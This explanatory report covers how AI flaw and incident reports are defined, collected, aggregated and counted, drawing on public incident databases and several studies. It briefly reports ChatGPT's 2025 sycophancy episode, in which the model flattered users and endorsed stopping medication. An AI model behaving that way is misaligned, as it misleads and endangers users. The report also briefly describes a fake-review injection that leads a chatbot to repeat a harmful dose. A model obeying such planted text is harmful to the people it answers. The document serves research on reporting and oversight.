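# Aggregating reports of AI flaws and harms to find systemic problems

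## What gets reported when an AI system fails, and to whom

AI flaw and incident reporting means telling someone who can act, or who keeps a record, that an AI system has failed or harmed someone. Reports come from users, security researchers, journalists, employees and sometimes the companies that run the systems. Developers depend on these reports because testing before release cannot cover every use, and automated monitoring afterwards misses many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

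Most organisations that receive reports handle them one at a time, which works for a fault that one engineer can reproduce and repair but works badly for a problem that shows up only when reports are compared. For example, if a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants of one age group more often than others, no single rejected applicant can show it. Anyone who wants to compare reports first has to know what they describe and where they end up. Neither is simple, because the vocabulary comes from computer security, safety engineering and news archiving, and the same word can mean different things to different recipients.

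### From flaw to incident

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot draws on product labels and customer reviews, and it occasionally repeats a dose from a review as if it came from the label.

A pharmacist at the chain tests the chatbot, and it recommends a dose of children's fever syrup three times the labelled maximum. She has found a *flaw*, which is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It is a flaw even if nobody has been harmed. She emails the chain's technical staff about it, and her email is a *report*, a single submission by one person or organisation about a system's behaviour or its effects. A safety engineer would call the same problem a *hazard*, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. That term emphasises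 the injury that might follow rather than the broken policy.

Some weeks later a security researcher posts a fake review with an absurd dose and finds that the chatbot repeats the dose to anyone who asks. The chatbot therefore also has a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, instead defines hazard and vulnerability in the same words and separates them only by the profession that uses each term. The narrower sense, which requires an attacker, is closer to security practice. CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities that the non-profit MITRE manages, includes only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The wrong answer the pharmacist saw involved no attacker, so it would not meet that test.

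A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a father fills a syringe on a chatbot's advice but mentions the dose on the phone to a pharmacist, who stops him. If another parent follows the same advice without checking and their child goes to hospital, that is an *incident*, because harm has occurred in the real world and the AI system had a part in it.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a near miss from a hazard by whether something independent of the system breaks the chain of events. If the chatbot's own dose filter had withheld the answer, the guide would usually not count the episode as a near miss, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed.

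### Two definitions of a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word "flaw" for problems, such as biased output, that the security definition of a vulnerability leaves out. It defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This report uses the definition by Longpre and colleagues given above, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy".

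The two can give different answers about the pharmacy. Under the first, the answer depends on what the developer documented. If the developer promised in the documentation that doses would come from product labels, a dose taken from a review falls outside the intent and is a flaw. If the documentation does not mention doses, or lists occasional dosing errors as a known limitation, the case for calling it a flaw is weaker, because the behaviour is no longer clearly out of scope or even unexpected. Cattell and colleagues anticipate some of this, and want fuller model cards (documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits), a way to extend the scope to common uses that the developer did not foresee, and an independent panel to settle disputes.

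Their definition has the advantage that a reporter and a developer who disagree can both check a mistake against a written scope, which matters because machine-learning models are bound to make some mistakes. But the company whose product is in question writes that scope. The wording of Longpre and colleagues also covers implicit policies, so a policy against telling parents to overdose their children counts even if nobody at the pharmacy wrote it down. This makes their definition vaguer, because people disagree about which policies are implicit. The vagueness seems acceptable for collecting reports, since an analyst can discard an irrelevant record but cannot recover one that a narrow rule excluded. From here on, "flaw" is used in Longpre and colleagues' sense.

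### Whether unrealised harm counts

The disagreement over "incident" has larger consequences because the public collections count incidents. The three most important collections are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries; and the independent AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository.

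For the AI Incident Database, an incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. A danger that has not yet led to any such event is an "issue". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to it. AIAAIC, as Sidhu and colleagues report, counts sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises once the public knows of them, whether they did harm or only could have. Applied to the pharmacy chatbot, the three definitions produce these labels:

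| Stage | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a wrong dose and nobody acts on it | Issue, or outside its scope | Hazard, if injury is plausible | Unclear: no disruption or emergency yet |
| A pharmacist stops the father in time | Incident | Hazard | Incident, if the emergency becomes public |
| A child goes to hospital | Incident | Incident | Incident, once public |

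In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to harmonise their own term, "issue", with it. The October 2026 edition of the database's guide still uses "issue". Even if the two terms were fully merged, the case of the father with the syringe would still be an "incident" in one collection and a "hazard" in the other.

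In practice the gap is wider than the definitions suggest. In its entries for 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* labels as a hazard a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. It gives the same label to an entry about Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre components. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to presume that forecasts, speculative scenarios, benchmark failures and demonstrations of an attack that hurt nobody are not incidents.

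Aviation supplies the best argument for recording events that stopped short of harm. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* illustrates the airline usage with a cockpit fire. If the fire burns the crew, it is an "accident". If they quickly put it out, it is an "incident", meaning an event in which the risk of an accident rose substantially. Both fires may have the same cause, so an engineer can learn as much from the one that was put out. However, deciding that an event nearly caused harm requires a judgement about what would have happened, and lawmakers want a firmer definition when they attach duties to a term. Sidhu and colleagues find that most policy-oriented definitions, including the EU's, cover only realised harm. They also find no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems.

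Both kinds of event are worth collecting, as long as each record shows which kind it is. A total that combines them does not measure how much harm AI has done.

### Who receives reports

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 prominent reporting channels. Four belonged to developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). A developer's channel takes reports about that developer's own products. Staff check whether a report is within the channel's scope, try to reproduce the problem, and then fix it or decline to. Some channels are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid findings. Scope can be narrow. Google, for example, distinguishes four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere.

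Security coordinators take reports from people who find flaws, pass them privately to the suppliers who can fix the problem, and arrange for publication after the suppliers have had time to do so. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is one coordinator, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also takes reports about any company's systems. This process suits the fake review in the pharmacy case better than the pharmacist's original complaint, because coordinators designed their procedures to deal with attackers.

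Editors or software gather news stories and submissions for public databases, sort them, and publish them for anyone to search. The databases don't repair the systems involved. The three collections above record events, while a fourth, the AI Vulnerability Database, concentrates on weaknesses in AI systems.

Regulators mostly hear from companies that are legally required to report, and only about harms or dangers above a statutory threshold. In the EU, such a report leads to an investigation of the individual case. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reports go to different authorities and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish them.

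Many reports never reach any of these recipients. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of the security coordinators. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, appear on social media instead. Recipients also do not pass reports on by default. In the pharmacy case, the chain would have the pharmacist's email, CERT/CC might have the researcher's finding, and a database would include the child's illness only if a journalist wrote about it or someone submitted it. All three concern the same underlying fault in one chatbot, but the people holding them might never learn of each other.

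### How the public databases began and how they work

The people who built the AI Incident Database, the first collection of AI incidents, modeled it on systems in aviation and software security. The US Federal Aviation Administration keeps a database that combines flight-log data with expert investigations, and the builders credit this kind of self-examination with part of the 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. In software security, CVE has given each vulnerability a single identifier since 1999, so that everyone who discusses it can be sure they mean the same one.

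Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, at first with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because no shared record of failures existed. Since there were no existing logs to draw on, the database's early contributors ran Google searches and read the promising links on the first three pages of results, leaving out anything hypothetical or academic. The database held more than 1,000 reports by its public launch, according to the Partnership on AI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*. McGregor had expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but writes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped.

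Press coverage therefore remains the main source. In the AI Incident Database, a "report" is a source document, often a news article, and several reports can support one numbered incident. An editor asks whether the source describes a specific event, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, and whether the evidence is adequate. The editor then attaches the source to an existing incident or opens a new one with a short neutral summary. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether each is true. Anyone may submit a report, but one person's reading has shaped a large part of the collection. The leaderboard on the database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and all anonymous contributors together with 156.

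The OECD's monitor, which entered its first phase in 2023, relies on software instead. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. Where the articles disagree, the monitor uses the most common label. Another model writes the title and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It then compares the event with the ten most similar ones to see whether they belong together. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to end up as a separate entry. It also warns that it does not independently verify the news.

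AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open public resource. Its editors compile entries by hand and accept submissions. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) mentions AIAAIC subjects as varied as job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and counts 1,009 incidents and 411 issues as of September 2024. A later dataset, in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), contains 1,478 AIAAIC entries.

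In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828, slightly above the true total because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers for May to July, and about 210 more followed by mid-November. The OECD's page showed about 18,935 entries that month, but this figure includes hazards as well as incidents.

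Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, made the three collections comparable. They took records from 2016 to early September 2026, kept only the OECD records that showed actual harm and a contribution by an AI system, and merged duplicates across the databases. This left 9,001 distinct incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together and 6,129 came only from the OECD. By this count, the OECD's monitor adds about twice as many incidents as the other two databases hold together, a much smaller lead than the totals on the databases' own pages suggest.

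## Fixing single reports and finding patterns across many

An analyst can use the merged list of 9,001 incidents to count the distinct events in the public record, but not to determine whether a particular hiring tool rejects older applicants more often or whether a fault that a developer fixed last year has come back. Either would be a *systemic problem*, meaning a recurring or uneven pattern of failure that an analyst cannot establish from a single report. The term is unrelated to "systemic risk" in EU law, which refers to large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

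### Four kinds of systemic problem

Some systems harm one subgroup more than others. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers in English but once in 50 answers in Spanish. A customer who gets a wrong dose in either language sees one mistake, so only a comparison of the two groups shows the difference. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found such a pattern in 2020 and 2021, when volunteers used its browser extension to report on YouTube's recommendations. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the pooled data showed the algorithm served a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted seeing, and that it affected non-English speakers most.

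Other failures recur across versions. Developers often retrain or replace their models, and Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem fixed in one version may return in the next. If the chatbot started quoting doses from customer reviews again after an update, a new pharmacist might report it as a new problem, and staff might not connect it with the report they closed a year earlier. Cattell and colleagues suggest keeping the examples behind every accepted report and rerunning them periodically.

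A single cause can also affect several products. The pharmacy chain may have bought its chatbot from a supplier that sells it to other chains, and the supplier may have built it on another company's model. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, downstream developers and the companies whose applications use a model's output, so none of them sees all the signs. If three chains receive one complaint each, each may dismiss its complaint as an oddity, but a supplier that saw all three would probably look for a fault.

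Finally, small harms can add up. If the chatbot steers customers towards a product that costs 50 cents more than it should, few of them will complain, but over ten million purchases they lose $5 million. Paeth and colleagues describe harms spread so thinly over thousands of people that they may be unobservable in any one person, and give recommendation algorithms as an example. Similarly, ride-share drivers who suspect they are underpaid see only their own fares. The FairFare tool pools drivers' pay data, and according to Dai and colleagues, its statistics have helped drivers organise and have influenced legislation.

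### Why handling reports one at a time misses them

The argument that single reports cannot reveal these problems has three premises. First, everyone expects machine-learning models to make some mistakes, so a single mistake may fall within the error rate that users and developers accept. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report of one missed spam message gives the provider perhaps a minor addition to its training data, and even thousands of missed messages may not change much.

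Suppose an office receives 10,000 spam messages a month and is willing to accept a filter that misses one in 1,000. Such a filter lets through about 10 messages a month, and a filter three times worse lets through about 30. With either filter, the chance that at least one message gets through in a month is above 99.99%, so a single report of a missed message gives the office almost no reason to suspect that it has the worse filter. To find out, the office needs to know how many spam messages the filter handled and how many it missed.

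Cattell and colleagues distinguish *one-off errors*, which fall within a model's expected error rate, from *systematic errors*, which come from biases in the training data and lead to harmful outputs. Their proposed reporting form includes a question about which kind the reporter has found. A customer who has seen one bad answer can't tell, though a researcher who has run several hundred prompts might be able to.

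The second premise is that the reporter cannot see other people's cases. A rejected loan applicant knows their own finances and the bank's decision, but not what the bank decided about similar applicants. Not knowing how others were treated can also stop people from reporting at all. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which people looking for harmful behaviour in algorithms were unsure whether what they had seen counted as harm, because they did not know how the system treated others.

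The third premise is that closing a ticket, the staff's record of one report, does not involve looking for a pattern. Staff can correct the answer, apologise and refund the customer without comparing answers in Spanish with answers in English, or this version with the last one. Fixing the problem can also make a later comparison harder. Cattell and colleagues note that users of cloud-based models usually cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

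If these premises hold, a company could handle every report correctly and still not know that its product has a systemic problem. But it might fix the problem without knowing that it was systemic. If an engineer traces one wrong dose to the customer reviews and stops the chatbot from reading them, the fix protects every customer, not only the one who complained. This works when someone can trace the cause of a failure and remove it. It works less often for machine-learning models than for ordinary software, because fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and engineers often can't tell from one case whether any of these is worth doing.

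### When one report is enough

The premise about expected error does not apply to failures so serious that no rate of them is acceptable. Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum from "not-even-once" incidents, which are issues the first time they happen, to problems that become visible only over billions of data points. In their spam filter example, an easy way to get any message past the filter is a "not-even-once" incident. One report of it is worth more than thousands of missed messages, because every spammer can use the method.

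*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how one team handled single reports and looked for patterns across many for Hyperscribe, an AI agent that works inside an electronic health record. Between September and December 2025, clinicians submitted 107 comments about it, and the team linked each one to an investigation. One of the problems the team opened for longer research was data from one patient contaminating another's, which is serious enough to act on after a single report. The team also sorted the outcomes of its investigations into categories and tracked how the feedback changed over the three months.

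So a team can investigate single reports and still count them, but what it can learn from the counts depends on the categories. Hyperscribe's categories mostly describe how the team responded, such as by deploying a fix, asking the clinician for clarification or explaining that the system had worked as designed. Counting reports in these categories would show whether the team was fixing fewer bugs and answering more questions, but not whether the agent made more mistakes with elderly patients.

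### Three conditions for acting on a pattern

In a position paper first released in June 2025 and revised a year later, Dai and colleagues propose a mechanism designed to find patterns, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. It collects reports about one specific system, such as ChatGPT or one bank's loan algorithm, and has to meet three conditions:

- *Individual reporting.* People affected by the system submit reports about specific experiences with it.
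- *Aggregation for evaluation.* Whoever runs the mechanism interprets the reports together over time, in order to describe in detail how the system behaves.
- *Action that depends on the evaluation.* There are results that, if they occur, lead the organisation running the mechanism to act.

The restriction to one system matters because a pattern is useful only if someone can change whatever produces it. People can act on a pattern without repairing the system. For example, a developer might restore an earlier version, a hospital might tell its doctors not to use a tool for certain tasks, and a non-profit might gather evidence for a discrimination case.

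Bug bounties often meet the reporting condition but usually fail the other two, because staff resolve each bug separately. Many also pay only the first person who reports a bug, which discourages the repeat reports that would show how common the bug is. Dai and colleagues mention a rare exception, an academic design for bounties on bias.

News-based databases depart further from the model. They cover events involving any AI system, and the people affected usually did not write the entries. One entry in the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The harm was that the police used the software at all, so the entry does not show how often or for whom the software fails. An analyst can count such entries by type and severity of harm, but the counts describe news events, not the behaviour of a particular product. The databases'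 operators also cannot change the AI systems involved, although a journalist or regulator might act on the entries.

Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism for an AI system that meets all three conditions and is in mainstream use. A hospital system in California has come fairly close. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments from doctors there about an AI scribe, a tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical notes. Doctors could comment on each note in the app. The researchers removed comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Together, these comments give reason to think that medication is a particular weakness of the scribe, which a doctor could not infer from correcting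 one misspelled drug name.

Patterns in these data can also mislead. The comments covered only 467 of 50,123 appointments, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine, but it seems to reflect one specialist's frequent comments, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. The researchers treat their results as signs that safety problems exist and do not estimate how common those problems are, which seems right, since doctors may also correct errors without reporting them. The project meets the reporting and aggregation conditions, at least as a one-time analysis, but not the action condition, because the researchers did not specify any result that would oblige the hospital to act. They hope to build a system that detects safety signals as they arise.

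### Consumer complaints and vaccine reports

Two US reporting systems outside AI show why the aggregation and action conditions matter. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about lenders, debt collectors, credit reporting and other financial services. It sends each complaint to the company involved, which has to respond. Consumers get an answer and sometimes a remedy, but the procedure handles each complaint separately.

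Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, insights from the complaint database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. Jacobs (2026), a data reporter at ProPublica, gives a more favourable account in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*. Jacobs repeatedly used the complaints to find larger trends and writes that they also helped federal investigators and regulators spot problems. Both accounts could be correct if officials read the complaints for leads but were not required to act on any particular pattern. The data can support this kind of analysis, since several academic teams have found problematic trends in them.

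In 2026 that analysis became harder for anyone outside the bureau. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reported that complaints had risen from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, and that the bureau was changing its portal because of abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. On 14 August the bureau announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own written accounts, which consumers had been able to opt in to making public for more than a decade (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The bureau is also dropping its data visualisations, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, and consumer advocates warn that the public will find it harder to see patterns of misconduct.

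The bureau said it withheld the narratives because they are a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". That description is fair. Anyone who treated the total number of complaints as a measure of misconduct would have concluded that financial companies became twice as bad in a single year. But outsiders would also need the text of the complaints to tell mass-produced ones from genuine ones, so withholding it does not make the remaining numbers more trustworthy.

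Reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) are also one-sided, but the agencies that run it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, still find them useful. VAERS collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Many of these problems would have occurred without the vaccine, so one report proves little. The agencies therefore look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. When they find one, they investigate it further and notify the relevant parties. The June 2026 revision of Dai and colleagues' paper still describes this monitoring as continual.

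The COVID-19 vaccines show both the value and the limits of aggregating reports. Doctors who published individual cases, not VAERS, first drew attention to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Those cases suggested a general risk, and only later analysis of VAERS reports made it clear that the elevated risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that an earlier breakdown by age and sex would have identified this group sooner. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test for identifying such groups.

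The contrast with the complaint database is therefore about how the reports are used, not their quality. In VAERS, an unusual pattern is itself a reason to investigate, whereas the consumer bureau's procedure ends once the company has responded.

### Sycophancy and delusions in ChatGPT

AI companies sometimes act on patterns without any formal mechanism, but they don't do so reliably. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was strikingly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they said. Users posted examples on social media in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed with conspiracy theories. By 29 April, about a week after the update, OpenAI had restored the previous version, and it later published an account of what went wrong.

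Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT, including "spiritual delusions" that the chatbot had apparently encouraged. Magazines and newspapers reported these accounts in May and June. Many of the cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. OpenAI responded much more slowly and less decisively.

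Dai and colleagues suggest the platforms made a difference. On X, likes and reposts crudely aggregated reports by pushing many examples of the same behaviour to the top of people's feeds and showing that others recognised it. Sycophancy was also easy to reproduce and often funny. Reddit threads and magazine features presented the delusions as personal stories, which are easier to treat as isolated tragedies.

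This is plausible, but the two cases differ in other ways that probably mattered more. Sycophancy appeared suddenly after a known update, and OpenAI could remove it by undoing the update, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The delusions developed over long conversations and could not be fixed that way. Two cases are too few to tell how much the platforms contributed.

Later research suggests that a warning about emotional use of ChatGPT was available well before either episode. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for emotional support or therapy began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They also built a monitor that sorts posts by topic and raises an alert when a topic's share of posts rises clearly above its past level. When they ran it on the old posts in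 chronological order, it raised an alert about therapy as early as 29 October 2024.

That result is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers already knew that therapy was the topic to watch. When they used topics learned only from the forum's first 16 weeks, the method never raised an alert. Someone who received the alert in 2024 would also have learned only that more people were confiding in ChatGPT, and would have had to investigate whether it was hurting them. About a fifth of the posts about therapy told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact.

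OpenAI was aware of the subject, and the same study lists what the company had made public about it. A document accompanying GPT-4o in August 2024 discussed emotional reliance on the model, and in March 2025 OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial on how chatbot design affects users emotionally. In August 2025, days before releasing GPT-5, it published a post about how it handled users' personal and emotional struggles. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote later that month that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" such use "for the past year or so".

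If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI had been following the trend since roughly the time of the first document. But outsiders cannot find in this record any commitment to take a specific action if the trend reached a certain point. More reports might have strengthened the case for acting, but they would not have created that commitment.

### What reports add to scanning conversations

Altman's remark points to an objection to collecting reports at all. A developer already has the conversations, so it could look for patterns there without waiting for anyone to complain. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this for its chatbot, Claude. Clio groups similar conversations with a standard clustering algorithm and has Claude write a label for each group. Like aggregated reporting, it is meant to reveal uses that nobody thought to look for.

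Other developers' monitoring focuses more directly on harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe layered systems in which fast classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower ones re-examine whatever the first layer flags, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures the classifiers missed. Such monitoring can lead to action, as in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model because the rate of content flags had risen.

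Scanning has a large advantage over reports because it does not depend on who chooses to report a problem. It also gives the total number of conversations, which the spam example showed to be essential. Scanning is probably the better method for a problem that is visible in the text and that the developer knows how to recognise.

But many harms don't appear in conversation logs. The pharmacy chatbot's logs would contain the wrong dose for the child, but not the trip to hospital. Someone whose partner has developed delusions may have no ChatGPT conversations of their own to scan, and a bank's loan algorithm produces no conversations at all. Outsiders can also collect reports without the developer's cooperation, which they would need to scan conversations that only the developer holds.

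Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that automated detection misses many incidents. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, they studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, as quoted at the start, but only 13.7% in the company's other cloud services.

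The figure counts Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers as "people", and most of the incidents were slow or failed services rather than harmful answers. The monitors tracked measures such as the share of failed requests, so their record is weak evidence of how well a system like Clio would do. Chen and colleagues also note that nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, so the gap may have narrowed since. Still, they found that users often identified the incidents in which a model gave invalid output, where a service can look healthy by every technical measure while its answers are wrong.

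Reports can also show how much a use matters to people, which its frequency does not. OpenAI's researchers classified only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as related to companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 complaints on the Reddit forum within about a week of the company replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and at least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional support or attachment. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers all messages and the second covers posts by people upset enough to complain in public. But a developer who looked only at the 1.9% could easily have concluded that few people would mind losing the old model.

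## Deciding what counts as one incident

Any total or trend in AI failures depends on the unit counted, as with the two ChatGPT percentages. An analyst can count reports, news articles, people affected, events, flaws or faulty model versions, and one of these counts can rise while another falls.

Autonomous vehicles' share of the AI Incident Database depends on whether you count incidents or reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, with 565 reports about them. The whole database then held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Autonomous vehicles made up about 6% of the incidents but 11% of the reports, probably because journalists write more about a robotaxi crash than about most other AI failures.

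There is no standard rule for deciding what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list several open problems: when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people or through many products.

### Incidents, issues and variants

Two years after its launch, the AI Incident Database held more than 300 incidents, and its review queue had filled with reports that did not qualify as incidents. At least nine of these reports concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian, so they had no specific harmful event to record. An event also counts as an incident only if it would not have happened without the AI. Even if the system's existence violated privacy, human guards might have done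 similar harm without it.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed three categories to deal with the backlog. The database still uses two of them, *incident* and *issue*. An incident is a harm or near-harm event, and an issue is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The checkpoint reports would be issues. A *variant* is an incident that has the same causative factors as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same intelligent systems.

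If people reported every misidentification at a checkpoint, editors who processed each one as a new incident would soon run out of time. Processing the later cases as variants takes much less work. Each variant gets its own identifier, in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. For example, AIID:2000.3 would mean variant 3 of incident 2000 in the AI Incident Database. The namespace lets other databases, such as national ones, use the same format without confusion.

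In the database's current guide, Atherton and McGregor keep the scheme but word it more loosely. Editors first ask whether a new source describes an event they have already recorded. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is another report on the same incident. A new event is normally a variant of an existing incident only if it involves the same system and has "substantially similar" causes and harms. When the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, editors open a new incident and can link it to the existing one as related.

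Editors may open a new incident even when an event meets the variant test, if combining the events would obscure different actors, places or responses. They may also give a disinformation campaign one incident number and a notable deepfake within it another, and the same article can support both. This makes the deepfake easier to find, but anyone counting incidents will count it twice. The AI Incident Database also describes its criteria as "adaptive" and its rule set as growing, so an increase in incidents between two years may partly reflect a change in the rules.

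### Articles grouped by software

The OECD's monitor uses a cluster of news articles as its starting unit. The four-day limit on adding articles to a cluster can inflate the count of incidents, because coverage of one event often continues for months, through lawsuits, investigations and anniversaries.

The monitor also produces composite stories, which are entries about a pattern or a group of events. A newspaper feature on chatbots and teenage suicide might mention four deaths, two lawsuits and a safety test. The software can count it as one incident because the OECD definition covers "an event, circumstance or series of events". A human editor could link the feature to each death it describes, but the monitor has no step for splitting an article across incidents.

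Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching OECD entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

The AI Incident Database also has composite entries, though fewer. The number of entries matching the same question rose from 2 to 12, and the number of harmful instances within them rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the increase in instances. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

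A change of method also complicates comparisons over several years. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, before November 2024 the monitor used an older model that judged whether a sentence described an AI incident involving two named entities, such as a company and its product. The OECD has been relabelling the older entries with its current method, but until it finishes, a trend line that crosses that date will partly reflect the change.

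Dividing the number of incidents by the volume of AI news removes some of the inflation. The OECD did this and found that incidents were rising in number but remained a stable share of the AI-related events its software detected. However, that share describes news coverage and doesn't measure the rate of harm per use.

### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues suggest deciding what to count before opening a database. Their SORT framework builds a question from four elements:

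- *Subject*: who or what is at risk. This can be people, but also systems, conversations or deployments.
- *Opportunity*: what exposes the subject to the harm.
- *Risk event*: the harm to be counted.
- *Timeframe*: the period of observation.

The question then takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In the self-harm study, the subject (S) was conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, and the opportunity (O) was the user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event (R) was a conversation in which the system encouraged these or failed to discourage them, and the timeframe (T) was a calendar year.

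The study counts conversations, so a single database entry can contain one risk event or thousands. The analyst therefore has to estimate a range for each entry. The framework separates full matches from partial ones. If the question concerns teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance, an adult's death or a teenager's attempt is only a partial match. When partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question may be too narrow.

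The subject and opportunity also define a denominator, which a list of incidents lacks. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Still, the estimated growth in harmful conversations, about 1.7 times, is much smaller than the almost tenfold growth in OECD entries on the same subject.

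SORT is most useful once there are records to search and some information about use. It does not replace a catalogue, because it has no rule for merging two records of the same death and analysts cannot use it to find a kind of harm that nobody has thought to ask about.

### One faulty update, counted several ways

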